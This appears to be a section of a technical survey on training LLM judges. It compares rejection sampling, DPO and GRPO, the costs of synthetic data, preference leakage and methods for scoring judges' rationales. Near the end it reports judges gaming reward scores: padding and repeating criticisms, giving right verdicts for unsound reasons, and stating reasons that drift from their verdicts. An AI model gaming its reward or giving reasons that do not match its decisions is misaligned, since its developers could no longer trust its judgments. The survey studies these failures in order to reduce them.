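Xu and colleagues trained FARE with rejection sampling and no DPO or reinforcement learning, yet FARE-8B beats J1's 8B judge by almost 14 points on JudgeBench. That gap needs explaining if rejection sampling is the weakest of the three methods.

| Judge | Method | JudgeBench, before | JudgeBench, after | PPE correctness, before | PPE correctness, after |
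|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | Rejection sampling | 48.3 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| J1, 8B | GRPO | 32.3 | 42.0 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| FARE-20B | Rejection sampling | 59.4 | 64.3 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| J1, 70B | GRPO | 48.6 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

FARE's lead over J1 comes mostly from a stronger starting model. Before training, FARE-8B's starting model was already 16 points ahead of J1's on JudgeBench, and J1 gained more from training in all four comparisons with FARE. FARE's lead is therefore not evidence that rejection sampling is better than GRPO. J1's larger gains don't prove that GRPO is better either, because a weaker model has more room to improve.

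**The amount of data** may have helped FARE, which had more than 100 times as many examples as J1, but having the right kind of comparisons probably mattered more. EvalPlanner gained just 0.2 points from quadrupling its data within one round, and FARE's small final round on code produced one of its largest gains.

Repeated rounds of rejection sampling kept FARE's judgments closer to what the current judge would write, but more rounds don't always improve accuracy. In Mahan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose over three rounds from 75.0 to 80.1 on UltraInteract but fell from 68.6 to 67.4 on UltraFeedback. This may be because a correct verdict on a maths or logic problem is better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct verdict on a matter of taste.

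Verdict-only examples are the easiest explanation to overlook. They made up about half of FARE's training data, and Mahan and colleagues' results suggest that SFT learns preferences well from such examples. Xu and colleagues didn't test training without them, so their ablation can't show how much these examples contributed to FARE's performance.

Xu and colleagues also didn't train a DPO or GRPO judge on FARE's data, and such a judge might have done even better. FARE shows that rejection sampling can produce a competitive judge when the starting model is strong and the training run is long.

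### Matching the method to the situation

The starting model's accuracy affects the choice because GRPO and DPO both need comparisons on which the judge's verdicts vary. If the judge is right 95% of the time on a comparison, only 23% of groups of five judgments will contain a mistake, and the rest give GRPO no training signal. KTO is an option when few comparisons have both right and wrong judgments.

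The boundaries in the table are rough, and the advice for large datasets relies on comparisons across different starting models.

| Labels available | Compute | Starting model's accuracy | Suggested method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000, detailed enough to expose guesses | One short training run | Low because many outputs are unusable | Rejection sampling, with a teacher if necessary | The judge mainly has to learn to finish and state a verdict |
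| Several thousand comparisons | Enough to sample judgments in batches | Above chance, with verdicts that vary | A short SFT stage, then two rounds of DPO on different comparisons | DPO beat SFT on the same data, and a second round helped more than extra data |
| 20,000 or more, mostly reliable | GPUs that can generate and train in the same run | Above chance, with verdicts that vary | GRPO, especially for a small judge | It beat DPO clearly at 8B and slightly at 70B |
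| Hundreds of thousands or more, in several formats | A long run with simple software | Already high | Repeated rejection sampling, with many verdict-only examples | FARE improved this way, and SFT is easier to run |
| Many, all resembling what the judge will assess | Too little to write rationales in use | Any | SFT on verdicts only, or a scalar model | Both do well on familiar data, but poorly on unfamiliar reasoning |
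| Any number | Any | Near chance, although the verdicts are readable | A stronger starting model before any training | Most right verdicts would be guesses |

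## What synthetic data saves and what it costs

A judge's training set contains answers, labels and judgments, and a model or program can supply any of them. Each substitution saves a different kind of human work and has its own risks.

| Synthetic part | What the developer gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Large numbers of comparisons at a chosen difficulty, often with a known label | The worse answer contains a clue, or the comparisons are unlike real ones |
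| Labels | A verdict for about a cent | The labelling model makes mistakes or has biases |
| Judgments | Written rationales, which human labels rarely include | The judge learns a teacher's style and preferences, or bad reasoning behind a right verdict |

Developers can choose separately whether people or models produce the answers, the labels and the written judgments. For example, they can pay people to label model-written answers, then have the judge write the judgments. The *Self-Taught Evaluators* recipe used models for all three.

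### What a fixed budget buys

*Human or Synthetic?* estimates that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. Its synthetic comparisons cost one cent each for general requests and two cents each for summaries. Writing the conversations and answers for about 105,000 general comparisons cost $16. Labelling them cost $1,053 because the labelling model voted 32 times on each comparison. One vote per comparison would have cost about $33 in total. The $1,068 total would have bought about 820 human-labelled comparisons.

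Human labels can be cheaper than that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large data-collection project for reward models, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, or 10 to 70 times the synthetic price. But the annotation took about nine months, so synthetic data may save more time than money.

*Human or Synthetic?* measured how spending on training data affects quality by training three small base models as assistants, using SFT and then DPO. An LLM judge compared their answers with reference answers. On general requests, synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. The best human dataset overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data.

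The human and synthetic datasets contained different answers as well as different labels, so the experiment can't show which labels are better. Human datasets also vary in quality. One of those tested infers preferences from Reddit scores, and training on it made all three models worse.

No mixture of human and synthetic data had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone. The mixtures used 1% to 5% of a $13,000 budget for synthetic data and the rest for human data. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56% with the mixtures, 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. The 1% mixture had nearly as many human comparisons as the human-only set, plus about 6,700 synthetic ones, but did slightly worse.

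These models were assistants, but the evidence on judges is similar. The best mixtures of human and synthetic data that Wang and colleagues tried barely beat human labels alone. Andrei (2024) advises using at least 60% human-labelled preferences in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge with Synthetic Data*, but gives no data for the figure. The advice comes from Atla, a company that builds judges.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human verification and automatic curation in stages. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. An 8B reward model trained on 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. The paper credits most of the gain to the human work, which covered only a few per cent of the pairs.

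A developer who can afford only a few hundred human labels should probably use them to check the synthetic data rather than to train the model. In the summary experiment, training on 230 human comparisons cut a Qwen model's win rate from 41% to 20%, and the win rate recovered only with about 6,000 comparisons.

### Wrong labels that survive the filter

Rejection sampling removes some mislabelled comparisons, but fewer as the developer samples more judgments.

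Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and each judgment picks the truly better answer 80% of the time. The developer samples $K$ judgments and keeps the comparison if at least one matches the label. A correctly labelled comparison survives with probability $1-0.2^K$ and a mislabelled one with probability $1-0.8^K$, so the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-0.8^K)}{0.1\,(1-0.8^K)+0.9\,(1-0.2^K)}$$

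| Judgments sampled | Correctly labelled comparisons kept | Mislabelled comparisons kept | Wrong labels among the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 59% | 6% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 97% | 10% |

When developers sample 16 judgments per comparison, the filter removes almost none of the noise from wrong labels. They can avoid this by keeping every judgment that matches the label, instead of one per comparison. Mislabelled comparisons then supply only 3% of the kept judgments, however many the developers sample, because the judge seldom agrees with a wrong label.

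A stricter rule requires three of four judgments to match the label. It keeps 74% of the comparisons, the same share as sampling once, but only 0.4% of those are mislabelled. However, it also removes many comparisons that are hard for the judge.

DPO has no such protection against wrong labels if the developer keeps every pair. Judgments that match the label outnumber those that don't by four to one when the label is correct, and the ratio reverses when it is wrong. Correctly labelled and mislabelled comparisons therefore produce the same number of pairs on average, so if 10% of comparisons are mislabelled, 10% of the pairs teach the wrong preference.

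These figures assume that the judge is equally accurate on every comparison, that its repeated judgments are independent, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. In practice, a judge often repeats its mistakes. If it always gave the same verdict on a comparison, 3% of the surviving labels would be wrong under every rule, including the three-out-of-four rule.

The third assumption matters most when a model wrote the labels. If the labelling model and the judge both favour long answers, the judge may agree with 80% of the wrong labels as well as 80% of the right ones. In that case, 10% of the surviving labels would be wrong under every rule. It therefore makes sense to choose a labelling model from a different model family than the judge.

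People can check the synthetic labels directly by labelling a random sample of the comparisons that survived the filter. If 12 labels out of 200 are wrong, the error rate is about 6%, give or take three percentage points. Because people also disagree with each other, two people should label each comparison, which costs roughly $520 at the price above. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors gave the same label to 80% of general comparisons but only 60% of summary comparisons. When annotators disagree that often, a synthetic label that differs from one person's label isn't necessarily wrong.

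### Judgments written by a teacher

A stronger teacher doesn't always make a better judge. Mahan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general requests by rejection sampling, with different models writing the first round of judgments. The judge then wrote the judgments for the second and third rounds itself, except in the table's last row, where GPT-4 wrote all of them. The table gives majority-vote accuracy in per cent after each round.

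| First source of judgments | UltraFeedback, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | RewardBench, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the judge itself | 68.6 / 67.7 / 67.4 | 77.3 / 77.6 / 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5 / 70.1 / 69.6 | 77.1 / 68.8 / 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9 / 68.6 / 71.7 | 69.6 / 75.6 / 78.3 |
| GPT-4 throughout | 62.6 (final) | 70.5 (final) |

After training on GPT-4's judgments alone, the judge scored lower on both tests than it had before training. It achieved the best scores in the table after one round of training on GPT-4's judgments and two more on its own. Mahan and colleagues conclude that on-policy training matters.

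The results for Llama 70B don't fit that explanation. The larger model's judgments were off-policy too, but they did little harm in the first round. The RewardBench score fell by almost 14 points over the next two rounds, when the judge wrote its own judgments. Each row seems to come from a single series of training runs, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

They also trained a "rationaliser", a judge that learns from rationales written with the label as a hint. After three rounds, it scored 73.2 on UltraFeedback and 90.8 on UltraInteract, about as well as the DPO judge. Its RewardBench score fell with each round, from 75.8 to 71.9 to 69.5 when trained on UltraFeedback, and from 68.6 to 61.4 to 58.2 when trained on UltraInteract.

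Mahan and colleagues suspect that the off-policy rationales are the cause, because the judge has to continue from its own rationales on new comparisons. This is plausible but untested. The rationaliser's learning rate, 20 times that of the other judges, could by itself have damaged its general ability. The hints may also have taught it to justify a verdict instead of working one out.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a better result from teachers. Judges fine-tuned on a teacher's reasoning before GRPO training showed less bias than judges first fine-tuned on verdicts alone. GPT-4o was the best teacher tested. The benefit from teachers agrees with the GPT-4 row in the table, where a teacher's judgments helped once the judge had also trained on its own judgments.

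The rationaliser got worse on data outside its training datasets, but its scores on those datasets did not show it. Testing the judge after every round on comparisons from a source that supplied no training data can reveal such a decline.

### Preferences inherited from the generator

A judge may favour answers from a model trained on text written by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this problem preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two chat benchmarks.

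Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. If the two judges agree, the score is zero.

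| Models acting as generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in both pairs that include Gemini and almost absent in the third, so it isn't inevitable. Li and colleagues also used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to generate data for new students. The original judges still favoured the new students descended from their own models by 19% to 22%. When the judges were different models from the same series as the original generators (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), the score fell to 8.9%. With judges from older series, it was 2.8%.

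Mixing in other data reduced the effect proportionally, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold for the share of synthetic data. The score was only 5.2% when they trained the students with DPO. They credit the training method, but the type of synthetic data had also changed. In the DPO experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of answers, and students can't learn a model's wording or layout from its labels as they can from its answers.

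Style seems to account for much of the preference. A small text classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer in 82.4% of cases, although the judges could not reliably recognise their students. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

A trained judge could inherit preferences from its starting model and from the teacher that wrote its judgments or labels. Li and colleagues tested ordinary prompted judges, so their scores don't measure how much a judge picks up a teacher's preferences by training on its judgments.

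Judges can also favour their own model family when no student is involved. As with self-preference, a high win rate is not enough to show this. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from judges in four open model families, with no judge assessing its own answers. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. They therefore compared different judges' support for the same family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so each judge's support for its own family was 7.6 points higher than the other judges' support.

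Across the four families, the extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human labels to the analysis did not reduce the effect, but accounting for how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced it by 61%. Much of the preference may therefore be for familiar text, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes it.

Other studies give mixed results:

- *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with human labels, found a preference for related models in most of the pairs it tested.
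- *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured +3.8 points for a Gemma judge, +2.6 for a Llama judge and −2.8 for a Qwen judge.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference after removing differences in question difficulty and answer quality.

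A developer therefore has to measure the bias in each new judge. One way is to exclude one model family from the training data, then test the judge on human-labelled comparisons between that family and one that supplied data. Suppose people prefer answers from the family that supplied data 50% of the time, an unrelated judge prefers them 52% of the time and the trained judge 60%. The eight-point gap between the two judges suggests that the trained judge inherited a preference for that family.

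As a second measure of the bias, Li and colleagues took how often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student and subtracted how often it wrongly chose the other model. The difference was 17.8 points. Instructing the judge to avoid the bias did not help (18.3), but adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3.

### Clues in the worse answer

Developers who construct a worse answer may leave clues unrelated to its quality. A model asked for a bad answer may make it short or hesitant. If a second model rewrites only the wrong answers, its phrasing distinguishes them from the right ones. The judge can then reach the right verdict in training without assessing quality, and fail on real answers, which lack these clues. The 82.4% result in *Preference Leakage* shows that even a small classifier can find substantial information about an answer's source.

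The developer can test for such clues by training a small judge on the answers without the user's request and measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons. This works best for answers to altered requests. Nobody can tell whether "Dolphin and shark" or "Frog and newt" is better without the request, so accuracy should be about 50% if there are no clues. An accuracy of 70% would mean that 40% of the comparisons contain a clue, assuming the judge is right whenever there is one and guesses otherwise ($0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$).

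A score above 50% is harder to interpret for other kinds of comparison, because some errors, such as "96 / 16 = 5" or a malformed tool call, are recognisable without knowing what the user asked. The developer can remove the suspected clue, for instance by having one model rephrase both answers, and see whether accuracy falls. It also helps to run the test separately for each way of making comparisons, because one faulty source can go unnoticed when most of the data is clean.

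The small judge has to train on the comparisons before the test. An untrained judge might score 50% because it hasn't learned the clue yet.

### Repeated training and loss of variety

Repeatedly training a judge on its own text is safest when the labels come from another source, because each round then at least rejects verdicts that contradict those labels. If the labels come from a majority vote of the judge's own verdicts, its consistent mistakes become labels too.

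Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on each of the easier 80% of comparisons and 30% of the time on each of the harder 20%. Its overall accuracy is 78%. With enough votes from the judge, the majority label is right on the easier comparisons and wrong on the harder ones. Training the judge until it always agrees with these labels makes it fully consistent but raises its accuracy to only 80%, because it is now wrong every time on the harder comparisons.

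Mahan and colleagues' rationaliser came close to this state, although its labels came from the dataset. After three rounds of training on UltraInteract, taking a majority vote of 32 judgments rather than one raised its accuracy on that dataset only from 90.4% to 90.8%, while voting added almost five points for the DPO judge. On RewardBench, voting added nothing for the rationaliser, even though it was wrong on about 42% of comparisons. It apparently made the same mistakes each time, so a developer could not use disagreement among its judgments to find doubtful verdicts.

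Using several generators can limit the loss of variety. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general answers written by people, by Llama itself or by four other models. They measured the variety of each version's output by perplexity, which is low when the original model predicts the text well. They also had each version judge news summaries and measured how much it favoured Llama's summaries over those from other sources.

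| Source of the training answers | Perplexity of the output | Extra preference for Llama's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 0.258 |
| Llama alone | 1.26 | 0.193 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| People | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Training on Llama's answers alone made the output slightly more predictable, while training on four models' answers made it less predictable and reduced the bias further. Training on human answers removed the bias. The resulting model chose the summaries from each source almost exactly half the time, which could mean that it was fair or that it could no longer tell good summaries from bad. In the 70B model, training on four models' answers again left less bias than training on one model's, but human answers did not remove it completely. Schaffelder and Gatt trained general assistants and then used them as judges, so the benefit may differ for a model trained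 on judgments.

More text from the same generator can't supply what the generator leaves out. Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, express this as a bound on the gap between a model's error on the real task, $R_{\text{real}}$, and its measured error on the synthetic training set, $\hat R_{\text{syn}}$:

$$\big|R_{\text{real}}-\hat R_{\text{syn}}\big|\le C\big[D(\text{real},\text{generator})+D(\text{generator},\text{synthetic})\big]+\big|R_{\text{syn}}-\hat R_{\text{syn}}\big|$$

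Here $C$ is the largest possible loss, and $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. $R_{\text{syn}}$ is the error on fresh synthetic data. More synthetic examples can shrink only the last term. If 20% of real comparisons involve code and none of the synthetic ones do, the two distances add up to at least 0.2. The bound then allows the judge's error rate on real comparisons to be 20 points higher than its error in training, however large the synthetic set is. The actual gap may be smaller, since a judge may handle code well without having trained on it.

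Continued training on one generator's text can also make a model worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, the win rate of Olmo-3-7B on general requests fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when spending on synthetic data rose to $1,000, and the share of answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The paper recommends measuring that share at every checkpoint as a simple warning sign, though a steady share doesn't prove that further training is safe. For a judge, the equivalent is the share of judgments that stop before giving a verdict.

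After each round, developers can also compare the accuracy of a single judgment with that of a majority vote. If voting no longer improves accuracy but the judge still makes many mistakes, sampling the same judge again will repeat the same judgments. The next round then needs comparisons from a new generator, or human labels for the cases the judge keeps getting wrong.

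## Training for sound reasons and order-independent verdicts

Rejection sampling and DPO both use a correct verdict as the sign of a good judgment. But with only two possible verdicts, a judge can be right by luck or by a shortcut, and a filter that checks only the verdict keeps the rationale anyway. The judge in the earlier example guessed on 60% of comparisons, and only 57% of its kept judgments were sound. Requiring it to be right in both orders raised this to 73%.

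Sun and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B judged two answers to a question about how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A divides the distance by 3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second and correctly gets 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying when converting the speed to metres per hour, and gets about five minutes. Qwen3-8B wrote two judgments that chose A. One identified the conversion error. The other called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A for using the "standard simplification" of the speed of light, although the rounding barely affects the result. Because both judgments chose A, rejection sampling could keep either, and DPO could use either as the chosen judgment.

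*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often right verdicts come with flawed critiques. Its team, at Alibaba, is separate from those behind *Self-Taught Evaluators* and SFR-Judge. On HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which people explained their preferences, the critique was flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a dedicated 7B judge. On maths problems, right answers rarely came with invalid working. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, so the figures probably include some sound critiques based on different points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the critiques, including its own.

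Several remedies from 2026 score the rationale separately. Sun and colleagues call theirs Decision Certificate Supervision (DeCert). *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains judges to base their verdicts on the differences that matter. Wang and colleagues compare the judge's critique with one written by a person.

| Method | Standard for a good rationale | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DeCert | Checks by models, with no reference rationale | SFT on the best of eight judgments, then DPO |
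| RightDiff | Differences that a teacher listed | SFT on filtered teacher judgments, then GRPO |
| Wang and colleagues | Human critiques, or a prediction of how well the judge's critique would match one | GRPO |

### Decision certificates

A decision certificate is a judgment in a fixed format. For each criterion, the judge makes a checkable statement about each answer and names a winner or declares a tie. It then weighs the criteria in a short paragraph and gives its verdict. The weights depend on the subject; for code and science, they are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity.

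Sun and colleagues give each certificate three scores between 0 and 1. One of these, soundness, measures whether the certificate's claims are true and follow from one another. Each claim takes the lowest score in the chain of claims it depends on, so one false premise lowers the score of every claim that depends on it.

To measure coverage, GPT-4o-mini reads the request and both answers, but none of the judgments, and lists up to six issues that should affect the choice. The coverage score is the share of these issues, weighted by importance, that the certificate addresses with sound claims.

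Decision support measures whether the verdict follows from the criteria. Let $d_k$ be how far criterion $k$ favours A, from −1 to 1, and let $\omega_k$ be its weight. The verified claims confine $d_k$ to a range from $L_k$ to $U_k$, which is the full range from −1 to 1 if the certificate establishes nothing about that criterion. The score assumes the value in each range that is least favourable to the verdict. With $v=1$ for a verdict of A and $v=-1$ for B, it is

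$$S_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1+B}{2},\qquad B=\sum_k\omega_k\min(vL_k,\,vU_k)$$

If a certificate for a science question shows that A wins on correctness but omits the other criteria, then $B=0.40-0.60=-0.20$ and the score is 0.40. If it also establishes ties on the other three, $B$ is 0.40 and the score rises to 0.70. The formula therefore gives higher scores to certificates that cover every criterion, even when one error is enough to decide which answer is better.

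The overall quality $Q$ is the geometric mean of the three scores. In the light example, both judgments scored 1.0 for decision support because their conclusions favoured A. The careful judgment also scored 0.94 for soundness and 1.0 for coverage, so its overall score was 0.98. The other scored 0.23 for soundness and 0.5 for coverage, so its overall score was 0.49.

Sun and colleagues rank the eight judgments of each comparison by $(O+0.5\,Q)/1.5$, where $O$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $Q$ is the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1. A right verdict scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so a wrong verdict always ranks below a right one, however good its reasoning. If the verdicts differ, the highest and lowest judgments form a DPO pair. If all are right, the best and worst form a "rationale pair", provided their quality differs by more than 0.25. Ordinary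 DPO gets no pairs from a comparison whose verdicts are all right. The method produced 10,000 SFT examples and 8,000 DPO pairs, including about 3,000 rationale pairs, from about 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons.

Adding the rationale pairs raised the consistent accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B judge from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench gain is 12 comparisons out of 350, which could be due to chance. The added pairs also gave the judge more training data, so better reasons may not explain all of the improvement on either benchmark.

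The result also depends heavily on the geometric mean. When Sun and colleagues used an ordinary average instead, consistent accuracy on RM-Bench was 43.0%, lower than without any rationale pairs. This is odd, because the two averages are about equally good at spotting faults. In a separate test, the researchers damaged 2,000 judgments in known ways and checked whether the scores fell:

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
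|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |

Each score detects faults that the others miss, which is a good reason to use all three. But a two-to-five-point gap in detection seems too small to explain a ten-point gap in accuracy. Either training is very sensitive to the choice of pairs, or results vary a lot from run to run.

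### RightDiff

A RightDiff judge writes a longer judgment in four parts. The judge first lists the differences between the answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, picks a winner or declares a tie on each criterion, and weighs the results to reach a verdict. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the request asks for them.

A teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote each part of the training examples from a separate prompt. The prompt for the criteria included the request and the list of differences but left out the answers. With the answers included, the teacher might have chosen a verdict first and then written criteria to fit it. Chen and colleagues used rejection sampling, discarding every judgment whose verdict contradicted the label or whose quotations did not appear in the answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000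 of the remaining judgments. They then ran GRPO on 5,000 other comparisons, which the fine-tuned judge had got right in two to six of eight attempts.

The GRPO reward multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons:

$$R=R_{\text{out}}\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)}s_{ij}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $K$ is the number of reference points taken from the teacher's judgment, and $s_{ij}$ is how well the judge's claim $i$ matches point $j$. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, matches each claim to at most one point and considers only the first $K$ claims. For example, if there are four reference points and the judge makes six claims, only the first four claims count. If the verdict is right, one claim matches fully and another half matches, the reward is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

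Under a verdict-only reward, GRPO gets no training signal from a group of judgments whose verdicts are all correct. Here it can still favour the judgments with better reasons, much as DeCert's rationale pairs do. But it can also make a judgment with a correct verdict less likely. In a group with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the third judgment has the correct verdict, but its reward is below the average of 0.5, so training lowers its probability.

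The next table shows what each part of the reward contributed. "Right for unmatched reasons" is the paper's measure of spurious correctness, which counts right verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference points.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right for unmatched reasons | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| GRPO, verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 2.5 |
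| GRPO, scores added instead of multiplied | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| GRPO, no limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| GRPO, repeated matching allowed | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| RightDiff in full | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Verdict-only training nearly doubled spurious correctness, while accuracy rose slightly on one benchmark and fell slightly on the other. This result is the clearest sign in these papers that rewarding verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, verdict-only GRPO similarly raised spurious correctness from 10.8% to 22.5%, while accuracy rose only from 74.5% to 75.1%. The full method reached 77.7% accuracy with 4.6% spurious correctness.

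### Matching human critiques

Wang and colleagues have GPT-5-mini extract the main arguments from the judge's critique and the human critique, then measure the overlap with an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's arguments that the person also made) and recall (the share of the person's arguments that the judge also made). If the judge made three arguments, the person made two, and they have one in common, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

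The judge trains with GRPO. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and −1 for an unreadable judgment. A right verdict with an F1 above 0.5 also gets a bonus.

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training comparisons came with human critiques. In a smaller trial, where half the comparisons had critiques, giving the bonus only for those comparisons produced worse results than giving no bonus. For comparisons without critiques, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. In the trial, this raised the average over seven benchmarks from 53.5 to 55.5 for a judge based on Qwen and from 61.7 to 63.6 for one based on Llama.

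In the main experiment, the 7B judge averaged 61.6 without a reward for its critiques and 63.4 with one. The paper reports the second average as 64.8, which does not match the seven scores listed beside it.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also relies on human reasons but multiplies the two scores, as RightDiff does. It treats the judge's reasons as an ordered list and gives more credit when those that match the human reasons come early. If a person gave two reasons and the judge's first and third match them, the score is $(1+\tfrac{2}{3})/2$, or 0.83. If the second and third match, it is 0.58.

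### Who scores the reasons

All these methods assess something harder to judge than whether a verdict is right, and they mostly use a model to do it. Wang and colleagues tested how well models do this on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When asked directly whether each critique was correct, GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels on 24 of them. When it instead compared each critique's main arguments with a human critique, it agreed on 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45 with the same change. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a scorer needs something to compare with.

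That is a worry for DeCert, which uses no human reasons. On 500 comparisons with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini found 29% of the issues people had listed, and 32% of the issues it named were on their lists. The full GPT-4o found 30% of the listed issues. A certificate can therefore score well on coverage while missing most of what people thought important. GPT-4o also wrote three of the eight judgments for each comparison, so a preference for familiar text could influence which judgments score highest.

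A model wrote the reference that RightDiff's scorer uses. Chen and colleagues call the reference points "human-verified", but people supplied only the preference label. One Qwen model wrote the points, another matched them, and a third wrote the reference for the HelpSteer3 test. The judge being trained is also a Qwen model. The fall in spurious correctness therefore shows closer agreement with Qwen models, and if they all overlook some kind of error, the judge will learn to overlook it too.

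Human critiques avoid that circularity, but a judge that finds a real error the annotator missed gets no credit for it. Wang and colleagues also warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit people from other regions or cultures.

Judges can exploit these scores by writing more. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, their judge produced long lists of criticisms, and its benchmark scores fell. Even when they rewarded F1, the judge eventually began repeating the same criticism, so they instructed the scorer to check for repetition. RightDiff's judge listed more than twice as many differences without a limit on claims. Before training on such a score, a developer could show people about 100 pairs of judgments that reach the same correct verdict and ask which judgment in each pair is better reasoned. If their choices match the scorer's little more than half the time, the score isn't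 worth using.

### Better verdicts or better explanations

The fairest test of whether scoring reasons improves verdicts is to compare it with verdict-only training on the same source data.

| Judge and test | Verdict only | With scored reasons |
|---|---|---|
| DeCert, Llama-3.1-8B, RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| DeCert, Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| RightDiff, Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | 71.8 | 76.1 |
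| RightDiff, Qwen3-8B, RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B, seven tests | 61.6 | 63.4 |

The verdicts improve by one to four points, and the explanations improve much more. Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 comparisons to change an important point, then checked whether the rationale changed with it. For the Llama judge, the share of rationales that changed rose from 64.5% to 88.9%. This makes it less likely that the judge is producing stock explanations, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the stated reasons determine the verdict. Con-J's rationales agreed less with its verdicts as training went on, which shows that a judge's stated reasons don't always match its decisions.

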